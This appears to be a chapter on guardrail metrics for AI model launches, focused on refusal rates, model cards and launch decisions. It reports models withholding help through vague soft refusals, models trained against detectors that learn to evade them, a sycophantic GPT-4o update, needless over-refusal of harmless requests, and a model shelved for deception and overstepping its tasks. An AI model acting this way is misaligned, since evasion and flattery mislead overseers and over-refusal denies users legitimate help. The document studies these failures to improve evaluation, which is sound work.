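A guardrail can more directly limit how many right answers a change loses. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (Zhang, 2026) fixed such a limit in advance when teaching a model to decline image questions with no right option. One existing method lowered accuracy on ordinary questions by only 0.37 points, but it lost 62 right answers while correcting 41 errors. Zhang's method scores how answerable each question looks and declines those below a cut-off. The cut-off was set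 on separate images so that at most 0.5% of ordinary questions would lose a right answer. In the final test, the method lost eight right answers out of 5,626 questions, and correct abstention rose from 55% to 74%. The scorer's default cut-off raised correct abstention to 92% but lost 298 right answers.

### Replies that withhold without refusing

The example rule counts only open refusals, so a candidate can pass by giving soft refusals, which are vague, empty replies. Suppose it openly refuses the same 50 requests as the baseline but gives soft refusals to 60 hard ones, of which the baseline got 24 right. The grader finds nothing to mark in those 60 replies and leaves them out of the score. The candidate then scores 736 out of 890, or 82.7%, and its measured refusal rate is still 5%. It launches, although the share of all 1,000 requests answered correctly has fallen from 76% to 73.6%.

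The candidate passes only because neither metric counts the 60 replies. If the team counts them as refusals, the refusal rate is 11% and the candidate fails the guardrail. If it counts them as wrong answers, success given attempt falls to 77.5% and the candidate fails the primary metric. Needless clarifying questions have the same effect when neither metric counts them. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) instructs its grader to treat ordinary clarifying questions and partial answers as non-refusals. That is reasonable for studying safety, but a launch rule with the same instruction could let a worse candidate pass in this way.

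A model can also pass a request on to a human or another system. If the team counts only the refusals that the model writes, it will miss requests stopped elsewhere. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) found that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 wrote refusals to 6.2% of a hard set of harmless prompts, while a separate classifier blocked another 17.4%. Counting only written refusals would miss nearly three-quarters of the combined total.

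A safety method can lower a model's measured refusal rate by suppressing answers without an explicit refusal. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2025) found that a method called CircuitBreaker had a lower over-refusal rate than the paper's own method, and explains the difference by saying that CircuitBreaker partly suppresses answers instead of refusing. This explanation favors the paper's own method, but it is plausible because CircuitBreaker works by disrupting the model's output.

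Training against the refusal detector makes substitution much more likely. Suppose a team penalises every reply that its detector flags. The model can avoid the penalty by answering properly or by declining in words the detector doesn't recognise, and when it can't answer a request, it can only do the second. With the phrase search that Khan and colleagues checked, a true refusal rate of 5% is measured as 4.1%. If training replaces every recognisable refusal with an unrecognisable one, the measured rate falls to 1.2%, all of it false alarms. Even if true refusals then doubled to 10%, the measured rate would be 1.1%.

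*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) reports a closely related result. The researchers trained two small models against detectors that looked for harmful content in the models' internal activity. When the detectors stayed fixed, the penalty fell to zero, but the models still gave harmful answers. When the researchers refitted the detectors after each training step, harmful answers became much rarer, but the models hardly ever refused. Open refusals made up at most 1% of replies to harmful prompts, so counting them would have revealed almost none of the change. The rest of the shift went to soft refusals, replies that only looked compliant, and disrupted text. For example, when asked how to make a bomb, one model gave a recipe for chicken fajitas, which it called a "bomb dish".

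A second experiment, which trained a larger model to be honest, had a better result. The model's replies stayed coherent and relevant, so training against a detector does not always produce evasion. But a launch team can avoid most of the risk with little effort by keeping the launch detector out of training. Developers who want to penalise refusals can train against a different detector and keep the frozen launch detector for the test.

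Adding a second measure to the training goal helps somewhat. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025), a model rewarded only for factual accuracy filled its replies with true but less relevant facts, and a judge preferred its replies to the original model's only 43.5% of the time. Adding a reward for relevance raised this to 54.4%, but it fell to 45.7% when the researchers put a heavy weight on detail.

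The launch test should grade the substance of every reply, and people should read a random sample of the replies that the software classed as attempts. In the example, about 6% of the candidate's apparent attempts were empty, so a sample of 200 would contain about 13 of them. That is enough to catch a problem of this size, but detecting a rise of one or two points would take well over a thousand replies. The readers should see both models' replies, mixed together and unlabeled. Some replies will be hard to classify. In experiments by Suresh and colleagues, one training method increased refusals so much that up to a third of a model's replies contained both a refusal and an attempted answer.

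### Users who stop asking

People learn what a product refuses and stop asking for it. The refusal rate on live traffic then improves although the model hasn't changed.

Suppose the candidate that refuses 45% of pharmacology requests receives 100,000 requests in its first week, 5,000 of them about pharmacology, and refuses 7% of the total. By the second month, users have taken four-fifths of their pharmacology requests elsewhere, and the product refuses 5,200 of 96,000 requests, or 5.4%. A guardrail measured on live traffic would show a rise of 0.4 points over the baseline, while one measured on a fixed set of requests would still show a rise of two points.

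The launch decision should therefore rest on the fixed set. In a live trial, the team can also count answered requests per user, including users who have stopped sending any. In this example, total answered requests fall from 95,000 to 90,800, a loss of 4.4%, even though the refusal rate looks almost normal. Tracking the number of requests in each slice helps for the same reason. Live refusal rates can also be misleadingly high, because someone who rewords a refused request three times may add four refusals instead of one.

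A fixed set of requests becomes outdated, and replacing it can bring the problem back. If the team draws new requests from recent traffic, pharmacology will make up about 1% of the new set instead of 5%, and the next candidate could refuse all of those requests with little effect on the metric. The team can prevent this by keeping some of the old requests, or by holding each slice at its original share unless that share declined for another reason.

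### A harm that no metric covered

Slices, tables and audits protect only against harms that somebody has thought of. OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT‑4o made the model sycophantic, a failure that no limit on refusals could have detected.

OpenAI released the update on Thursday 24 and Friday 25 April. By Sunday, the company could see that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the system prompt that night and started restoring the earlier version on Monday. The rollback took about a day. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time. According to Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025), people reported that the model had praised absurd business ideas and endorsed a decision to stop taking medication.

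OpenAI's account describes several separate failures. The update's changes together weakened the main training signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company's published rules already discouraged sycophancy, and its researchers were working on related problems such as emotional reliance, but none of this was part of the launch process. The evaluations that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users.

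OpenAI later said it was wrong to launch despite some expert testers' doubts. That is obvious in hindsight, but OpenAI's account doesn't include how often testers had similar doubts about updates that turned out well. If testers have doubts about half of all launches, always blocking a launch when they have doubts would stop many good ones. A workable compromise is to let any tester's objection delay a launch for a few days while the team tests it with a measurement, for example by having people compare 200 pairs of replies without knowing which model wrote them.

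Afterwards, OpenAI promised to treat behaviour problems such as deception and unreliability as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the evidence is qualitative or A/B tests look good. It said it would add sycophancy tests to the launch process, give hands-on testing more weight, sometimes let volunteers try a model first, and announce even subtle updates. Georgetown Law noted in July 2025 that outsiders could not verify any of this, because OpenAI had published only summaries.

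OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports sycophancy scores on a fixed set of conversations, where lower is better. GPT‑4o scored 0.145 and its successor, gpt-5-main, scored 0.052. In early A/B tests, sycophantic replies were 69% rarer among free users and 75% rarer among paying users. OpenAI had used a sycophancy score as a training signal, so the fixed-set result could partly reflect a model that had learned to produce replies that score well. The drop in live conversations makes that less of a concern, unless the same scorer judged both. The card doesn't give a sycophancy limit that would have stopped the launch.

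OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*, which compares ChatGPT's default models of August and October 2025, introduced tests for emotional reliance. In May, OpenAI had named this as one of the topics its launch process didn't cover. The list of guardrails grows after incidents, but each addition covers a problem that has already occurred.

### Good launches that the rule would block

A limit on refusals can also stop a candidate that has become better at refusing. Suppose a set of 1,000 requests contains some that are harmful and some that have no answer:

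| Kind of request | Number | Baseline refuses | Candidate refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless and answerable | 900 | 45 | 45 |
| Harmful | 60 | 30 | 54 |
| Unanswerable | 40 | 10 | 30 |
| All | 1,000 | 85 | 129 |

The refusal rate rises by 4.4 points, and the rule blocks a candidate that turns away nobody it should have helped. Published results contain much larger cases. Suresh and colleagues trained a small model, InternVL3-2B, on examples of good refusals, and its refusal rate on unanswerable image questions went from 14% to 88%. Neither version refused any of 176 requests to describe a picture. (Those requests were very easy, so they say little about harder ones.)

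The solution is to set a separate limit for each kind of request. Refusals of harmless, answerable requests may rise by at most two points. Refusals of harmful requests and of unanswerable ones may rise by any amount but may fall only by a stated amount. A single refusal rate for all requests can hide two failures at once. In the protein-screening test by Ali and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.8 refused 89 of 200 sequences and Claude Sonnet 5 refused 94. If a laboratory switched from Opus to Sonnet, its overall refusal rate would rise by only 2.5 points. But refusals of benign sequences would more than double, from 18 to 37 out of 100, and refusals of toxin stand-ins would fall from 71 to 57 out of 100.

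Separate limits depend on correct labels. If 3% of the "answerable" set is actually harmful, and a more careful candidate refuses 90% of those requests instead of 20%, the measured refusal rate rises by 2.1 points and the candidate fails. Reviewers should read the newly refused requests before blocking a launch. They should also read an equal number of other requests from the same batch, without knowing which are which, and drop every mislabelled request from both models' results. Otherwise, they might remove only the requests that hurt the candidate.

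Labels don't determine whether a model should decline a question that has an answer it doesn't know. OpenAI's card lists gpt-5-thinking-mini as the successor to o4-mini. On SimpleQA, where every question has an answer, the new model declined about half the questions and the old one declined almost none. The new model would have fallen far outside the example rule's margin and been blocked, although it gave far fewer wrong answers and its share of right answers was only two points lower.

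For a product like that, a limit on right answers lost is better than a limit on refusals. If the team allows a net loss of two points, the new model barely passes, based on the rounded figures. That net loss could mean that the new model lost right answers on 2% of the questions and gained none, or that it lost them on 10% and gained them on 8%. A stricter team could limit the right answers lost on individual questions, as Zhang did, but it would need the results for each question.

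## What AI labs and technology companies have published

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have all reported whether a new model refuses harmless requests more or less often than an earlier one. None of the refusal results below comes with an allowed margin, and no refusal rate stopped a launch in these cases. Most of the evidence comes from model cards and system cards, which describe a new model's tests and limitations.

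A refusal test on harmful requests alone can't serve as the guardrail. xAI's *Grok 4.20 model card* (2026) describes a test that consists of requests that break the company's safety policy, in several languages. A second model judges whether Grok helped or refused. xAI reused the test from its Grok 4 card, which makes versions easier to compare, but a model that refused everything would get a perfect score on it. (xAI also trains Grok on harmless requests.)

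### Google's "unjustified refusals"

Google also measures the opposite error, "unjustified refusals." It runs an automated test on borderline prompts, which look risky but which a model can answer safely, and publishes the change in refusals since the previous model. The table combines the results, in percentage points, from Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026) and *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026).

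| Automated test | 3.7 Flash against 3.6 Flash | 3.8 Flash against 3.7 Flash | Better direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text safety | +1.17 | −0.4 | Lower |
| Multilingual safety | −0.48 | +5.4 | Lower |
| Image-to-text safety | No change | 0.0 | Lower |
| Tone | −0.47 | +0.2 | Higher |
| Unjustified refusals | +0.84 | +1.1 | Lower |

Unjustified refusals therefore got worse twice in a row. Google still describes both models as having "low unjustified refusals" and as performing about as well as their predecessors on safety and tone. It had already used the word "low" in Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro* and *Gemini 3.6 Flash*.

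The Flash model cards give the change in the rate but not the rate itself, so readers can't tell what "low" means or how large the rises are in relative terms.

Both rises would fall within a two-point margin at face value, but neither card gives the number of prompts or a confidence interval. If 3.7 Flash refused 5% of the prompts and Google tested each model on a separate sample, a measured rise of 1.1 points would need about 3,500 prompts per model to pass a non-inferiority test with that margin. If 3.7 Flash refused 20%, it would need about 10,900. Google could use fewer prompts if it sent the same ones to both models, which it may well have done.

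The two results also resemble the gradual drift that can occur when a margin is measured against the latest baseline. They add up to 1.94 points. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* index page dates the two cards 13 August and 2 September 2026, less than three weeks apart. The sum is only a rough guide, because Google revises its prompts and automated graders and warns that results in different cards are not directly comparable. Rerunning a fixed reference model under the new conditions would show the total change.

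Google had good reasons to launch 3.7 Flash despite a rise of 0.84 points in refusals of borderline prompts. The model's score on DeepSWE, a test of long software engineering tasks, rose from 48.6% to 65.3%, and few teams would give up that gain to avoid the extra refusals. A published margin would show whether Google decided to accept such a rise before or after it knew the gain.

People at Google also review the content that the automated tests flag. For both models, they concluded that the losses were overwhelmingly false positives or not egregious. That helps explain how a model could launch with a 5.4-point loss in multilingual safety, which Google calls slight. But the reviewers were checking for egregious or dangerous material, and needless refusals are seldom either, so they would probably let a rise in refusals through.

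Gemini 4 Argon, Google's larger model of October 2026, apparently reversed the trend. According to thezvi, in *Gemini 4 Argon*, the safety, tone and refusal scores in its model card all improved, although the essay doesn't give the figures. It also accuses Google of selective comparisons in the longer safety report, which compared Argon with Gemini 3.8 Flash on some measures and Gemini 3.1 Pro on others, so that Argon always came out ahead. A team can avoid this suspicion by naming the baseline in the launch record before it tests the candidate.

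### "Better on both" at OpenAI

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) plots how often each model handles harmful requests safely against how helpful it is on legitimate requests. GPT-6 Astra did better on both than GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6. OpenAI calls this a Pareto improvement, which generally means a change that makes something better and nothing worse. It also says Astra is less likely to refuse harmless requests or to attach excessive or judgemental caveats.

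The two measures are more informative together because a model that only becomes more cautious usually improves on one and gets worse on the other. To improve on both, a model generally has to get better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, or at answering sensitive requests safely.

Requiring a candidate model to be better on both metrics is stricter than allowing one metric to worsen by a set margin. Suppose the baseline handles 90% of harmful requests safely and refuses 5% of harmless ones, while the candidate handles 97% safely and refuses 6%. The candidate isn't a Pareto improvement, because it refuses more harmless requests. Many teams would still want to launch it, and they could under a rule that takes safe handling as the primary metric and allows refusals to rise by two percentage points.

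Showing that a guardrail metric improved takes far more data than showing that it did not worsen by a pre-set margin. If the true refusal rate falls from 5% to 4.5%, a team needs about 22,400 requests per model for an 80% chance of showing that it fell, but only about 900 to show that it did not rise by two percentage points. If the rate hasn't changed, no sample size gives the team a good chance of showing an improvement, even though the new model does users no harm.

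A company that launched only Pareto improvements would not let refusals rise from one model to the next, at least on the requests it tests. OpenAI hasn't committed to launching only such models. It reports the improvement as a result rather than as a condition of launch, so the chart doesn't show what OpenAI would have done if Astra had refused slightly more.

OpenAI built its main set of harmful test prompts from difficult real conversations, many of which earlier models had handled badly, and warns that the error rates don't represent everyday use. It ran the evaluations on the model without the product's surrounding safeguards. A test like this would have missed the blocks by Fable 5's separate classifiers.

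According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the company trained Astra so that it can make the model more conservative for users flagged as potentially high risk, who may then get refusals on a wider range of dual-use topics. Over-refusal could therefore fall for most people while rising for a security researcher whose ordinary work resembles an attack. A team with such a feature should treat flagged users as a separate slice and also test the model on harmless requests in its conservative setting.

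OpenAI dismisses some regressions because they lack statistical significance. On requests that combined text and images, GPT-6 Astra did worse than GPT-5.6 Sol in the hate category, but OpenAI notes that the difference was not significant. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) makes a similar remark about minor regressions on erotic content. As with any inferiority test, a lack of significance doesn't show that the regressions are small.

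### Replaying old conversations through a new model

The GPT-5.4 card also describes a method that would suit a refusal guardrail. Before release, OpenAI took a broadly representative set of recent conversations with the earlier GPT-5.2 Thinking, with identifying details removed. It had GPT-5.4 Thinking write a new final reply for each conversation, and software labelled the replies for disallowed content and several kinds of deception. OpenAI used these labels to estimate how often the new model would produce such replies in ordinary use.

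For harassment, it estimated that 99.9534% of replies would comply with its policy, which leaves about 470 violations per million. A sample of 10,000 replies would contain about five violations, too few to show a modest increase. If 5% of replies were refusals, the same sample would contain about 500 refusals, enough to test a margin of two percentage points.

OpenAI does not report on refusals in this replay. The closest behaviour it reports is "requesting unnecessary confirmations", which it groups with deception and had seen in GPT-5.1 Thinking. Repeated requests for permission delay the user's answer, much as needless clarifying questions do.

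OpenAI's replay compared the new model with an old model's traffic, mainly to check for regressions. If the most safety-relevant categories had deteriorated more, OpenAI would have investigated further and judged the model more cautiously. It published no limit for this deterioration, and the replay doesn't stop a launch automatically.

Replay is also better at detecting large changes than small ones. OpenAI lists several sources of error, including shifts in traffic over time and the difficulty of recreating the settings in which people used the product. Its earlier research found that, despite these errors, replay could predict whether a behaviour was about to become much more common. A rise of one or two points in refusals might be too small for replay to detect.

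A team could reduce this error by having the baseline write new replies as well. The stored replies came from the live product, with its tools and its users' settings, while the candidate's come from an imperfect reconstruction. If a missing file makes the candidate decline a request, a team comparing that reply with the stored one would attribute the refusal to the candidate. If both models write new replies, the missing file affects both.

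Replacing only the last reply also hides refusals the candidate would have made earlier in a conversation. Suppose a user asks a pharmacology question, gets an answer from the baseline, and then asks for it as a table. The candidate might have refused the original question, but in the replay it only has to reformat the baseline's answer. A team can measure these refusals by replaying some conversations from the first request.

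A change in how often a model asks questions can also complicate the measurement. On HealthBench, a set of 5,000 realistic health conversations, OpenAI found that GPT-5.4 sought much less context than GPT-5.2. This made its answers more precise when the user had supplied enough information, but it did worse when information was missing. A guardrail that counted every clarifying question as a refusal would show only an improvement, even though the overall HealthBench score fell slightly, from 63.3% to 62.6%.

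### Safeguards at Anthropic

Anthropic has launched models that improved on one measure of refusal and got worse on another. It reported that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious coding requests more reliably than its predecessor but refused harmless ones more often. Sonnet 5 would have failed a rule that required improvement on both. Whether it would have stayed within a two-point margin depends on how much over-refusal rose and which harmless requests Anthropic counted.

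For Claude Fable 5, Anthropic gave a rate instead of a comparison, stating that the model's safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions. This differs from a refusal rate, partly because a session can contain many requests. If the average session has ten, 5% of sessions could mean anything from 0.5% of requests, if the safeguards block one request in each affected session, to 5%, if they block all of them. The figure also includes both justified and unjustified triggers. In Anthropic's own apps, an older model answered the blocked prompts, so some of these users still got help. The figure is also an average over all subjects, so the rate can be much higher in some, as in the rare-disease test that Fable 5 almost entirely refused.

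When Anthropic released Fable 5.1, it accepted that its safeguards would still block some harmless use. This is reasonable for a company that worries more about giving a dangerous answer than about refusing a harmless request. It also means that Anthropic had at least a rough idea of how much over-refusal it would tolerate. Users would learn more if Anthropic published that level, especially with separate figures for biology and cybersecurity, where the independent tests found most of the refusals.

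### A launch stopped by alignment tests

Reuters reported on 28 September 2026, citing the Wall Street Journal, that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. According to the Journal, the model showed more deception and had more trouble staying within its authorised tasks.

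A lab will sometimes hold back a model for a reason other than weak capabilities. OpenAI's decision to do so is some evidence that it meant its promise, made after the sycophancy episode of 2025, to let behaviour problems block a launch. In early September, the company had also described "blocking" alignment evaluations that Astra models go through before staff can use them widely.

But we can learn little about numerical margins from this case. Saying that a model fell short of a standard implies that the standard existed beforehand, but it may have been a broad judgement rather than a number. The reported problems were deception and overreach, not refusals, and a candidate could be honest and stay within its instructions while refusing twice as many harmless requests.

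### Airbnb's reviewers

Airbnb has published more about what happens after a guardrail is breached. Its teams run many experiments on the same website, and a change that helps one team can hurt another. *Guardrail metrics*, a guide from the software vendor Mixpanel, quotes an example from Airbnb's engineering blog in which removing a host's house rules from the checkout page might raise bookings but lower ratings.

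The example is hypothetical, but it resembles the refusal problem in that a metric rises because the product withholds something people need. It also shows that a guardrail metric can take a long time to measure. Guests rate their stay only after it ends, perhaps weeks after booking, so a short experiment would record the extra bookings but miss many of the bad ratings. An AI team that measures refusals offline, however, has its result before launch.

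Airbnb's Experiment Guardrails system checks each proposed change against company-wide metrics. If a change fails any guardrail, the affected teams and other stakeholders examine it. InfoQ reported in 2021 that the system flagged about 25 experiments a month, and that about five of them stopped after review.

When an experiment at Airbnb breaches a guardrail, the team that proposed the change discusses it with people from outside the team. For an AI model, those people might include whoever is responsible for customers in medicine or science, among whom a small overall rise in refusals could be concentrated. An AI company launches far fewer models than Airbnb runs experiments, so it could review every breach this thoroughly.

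The threshold for escalation depends on an experiment's coverage, the share of users it reaches, because an effect on a small group shrinks in the company-wide average. A change that cuts bookings by 5% among a tenth of users lowers total bookings by only 0.5%, if those users book as often as everyone else. AI teams face the same dilution when a candidate model's new refusals all concern one subject.

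Airbnb uses a separate system, Safe Deploys, to detect sudden damage. Lin, Ramasamy and colleagues explain in *How Airbnb safeguards changes in production* that it gives nearly immediate results, but only for an experiment's first 24 hours. This is long enough to catch major faults, and the team then relies on slower, more comprehensive calculations. Spotify also separates its early checks for worsening metrics from its final test of whether they stayed within the margin.

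### Which parts of the method are public

The table compares the organizations on five parts of the method, based on the accounts above. "Not stated" means only that these accounts give no such limit or case.

| | OpenAI | Google | Anthropic | Airbnb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measure paired with the main goal | Yes, helpfulness on legitimate requests | Yes, unjustified refusals | Yes, over-refusal | Yes, company-wide metrics |
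| Comparison with the previous version | Yes | Yes, in percentage points | Yes for Sonnet 5 | Yes, by experiment |
| Numerical limit | Not stated for refusals | Not stated for refusals | Not stated for model launches | Yes, for escalation |
| Limit set in advance | Not stated for refusals | Not stated for refusals | Not stated for model launches | Yes, for escalation |
| Launch stopped by the limit | Not stated for refusals | Not stated for refusals | Not stated for refusals | About five experiments a month, after review |

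Anthropic came closest to publishing a margin for refusals in its research on Constitutional Classifiers, where it tuned the filters to raise the false positive rate by at most half a percentage point on one set of conversations. Anthropic used this limit to guide development and didn't present it as a condition for launching a model. Spotify has published a complete launch rule with margins set in advance, but for features of its own product.

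A company may have a refusal limit that its model card doesn't mention. Google states that Gemini 3.7 Flash and 3.8 Flash both met "required launch thresholds" for child safety, which expert teams had developed, but it doesn't give their values. It may have similar unpublished thresholds for refusals, or it may look at the change in refusals and decide without a pre-set limit.

Companies have some reasons to keep a limit private. An exact threshold for harmful replies might help people who want to misuse the model. Publishing a limit on refusals of harmless requests carries much less of that risk, but it would make every exception visible. Companies may also want room to judge each launch as a whole. thezvi writes that the large labs increasingly run many tests and then decide how the results look overall. In thezvi's view, this works at a company that takes safety seriously and fails completely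 at one that only pretends to, and so far the labs' decisions have seemed reasonable. thezvi is writing about dangerous capabilities, but the same problem applies to refusals, because users can't tell from a card which kind of company they are dealing with.

Google would have to add the least, since it already publishes the change in refusals. A model card could report, for example, that the baseline refused 5.0% of 20,000 harmless requests and the candidate refused 5.6%, with a 90% interval of 0.2 to 1.0 points for the rise. It could also report that the company approved a two-point margin before testing, and give the date. Readers could then check whether the rise stayed within the margin, although they would still have to trust the company about the date and the choice of requests.
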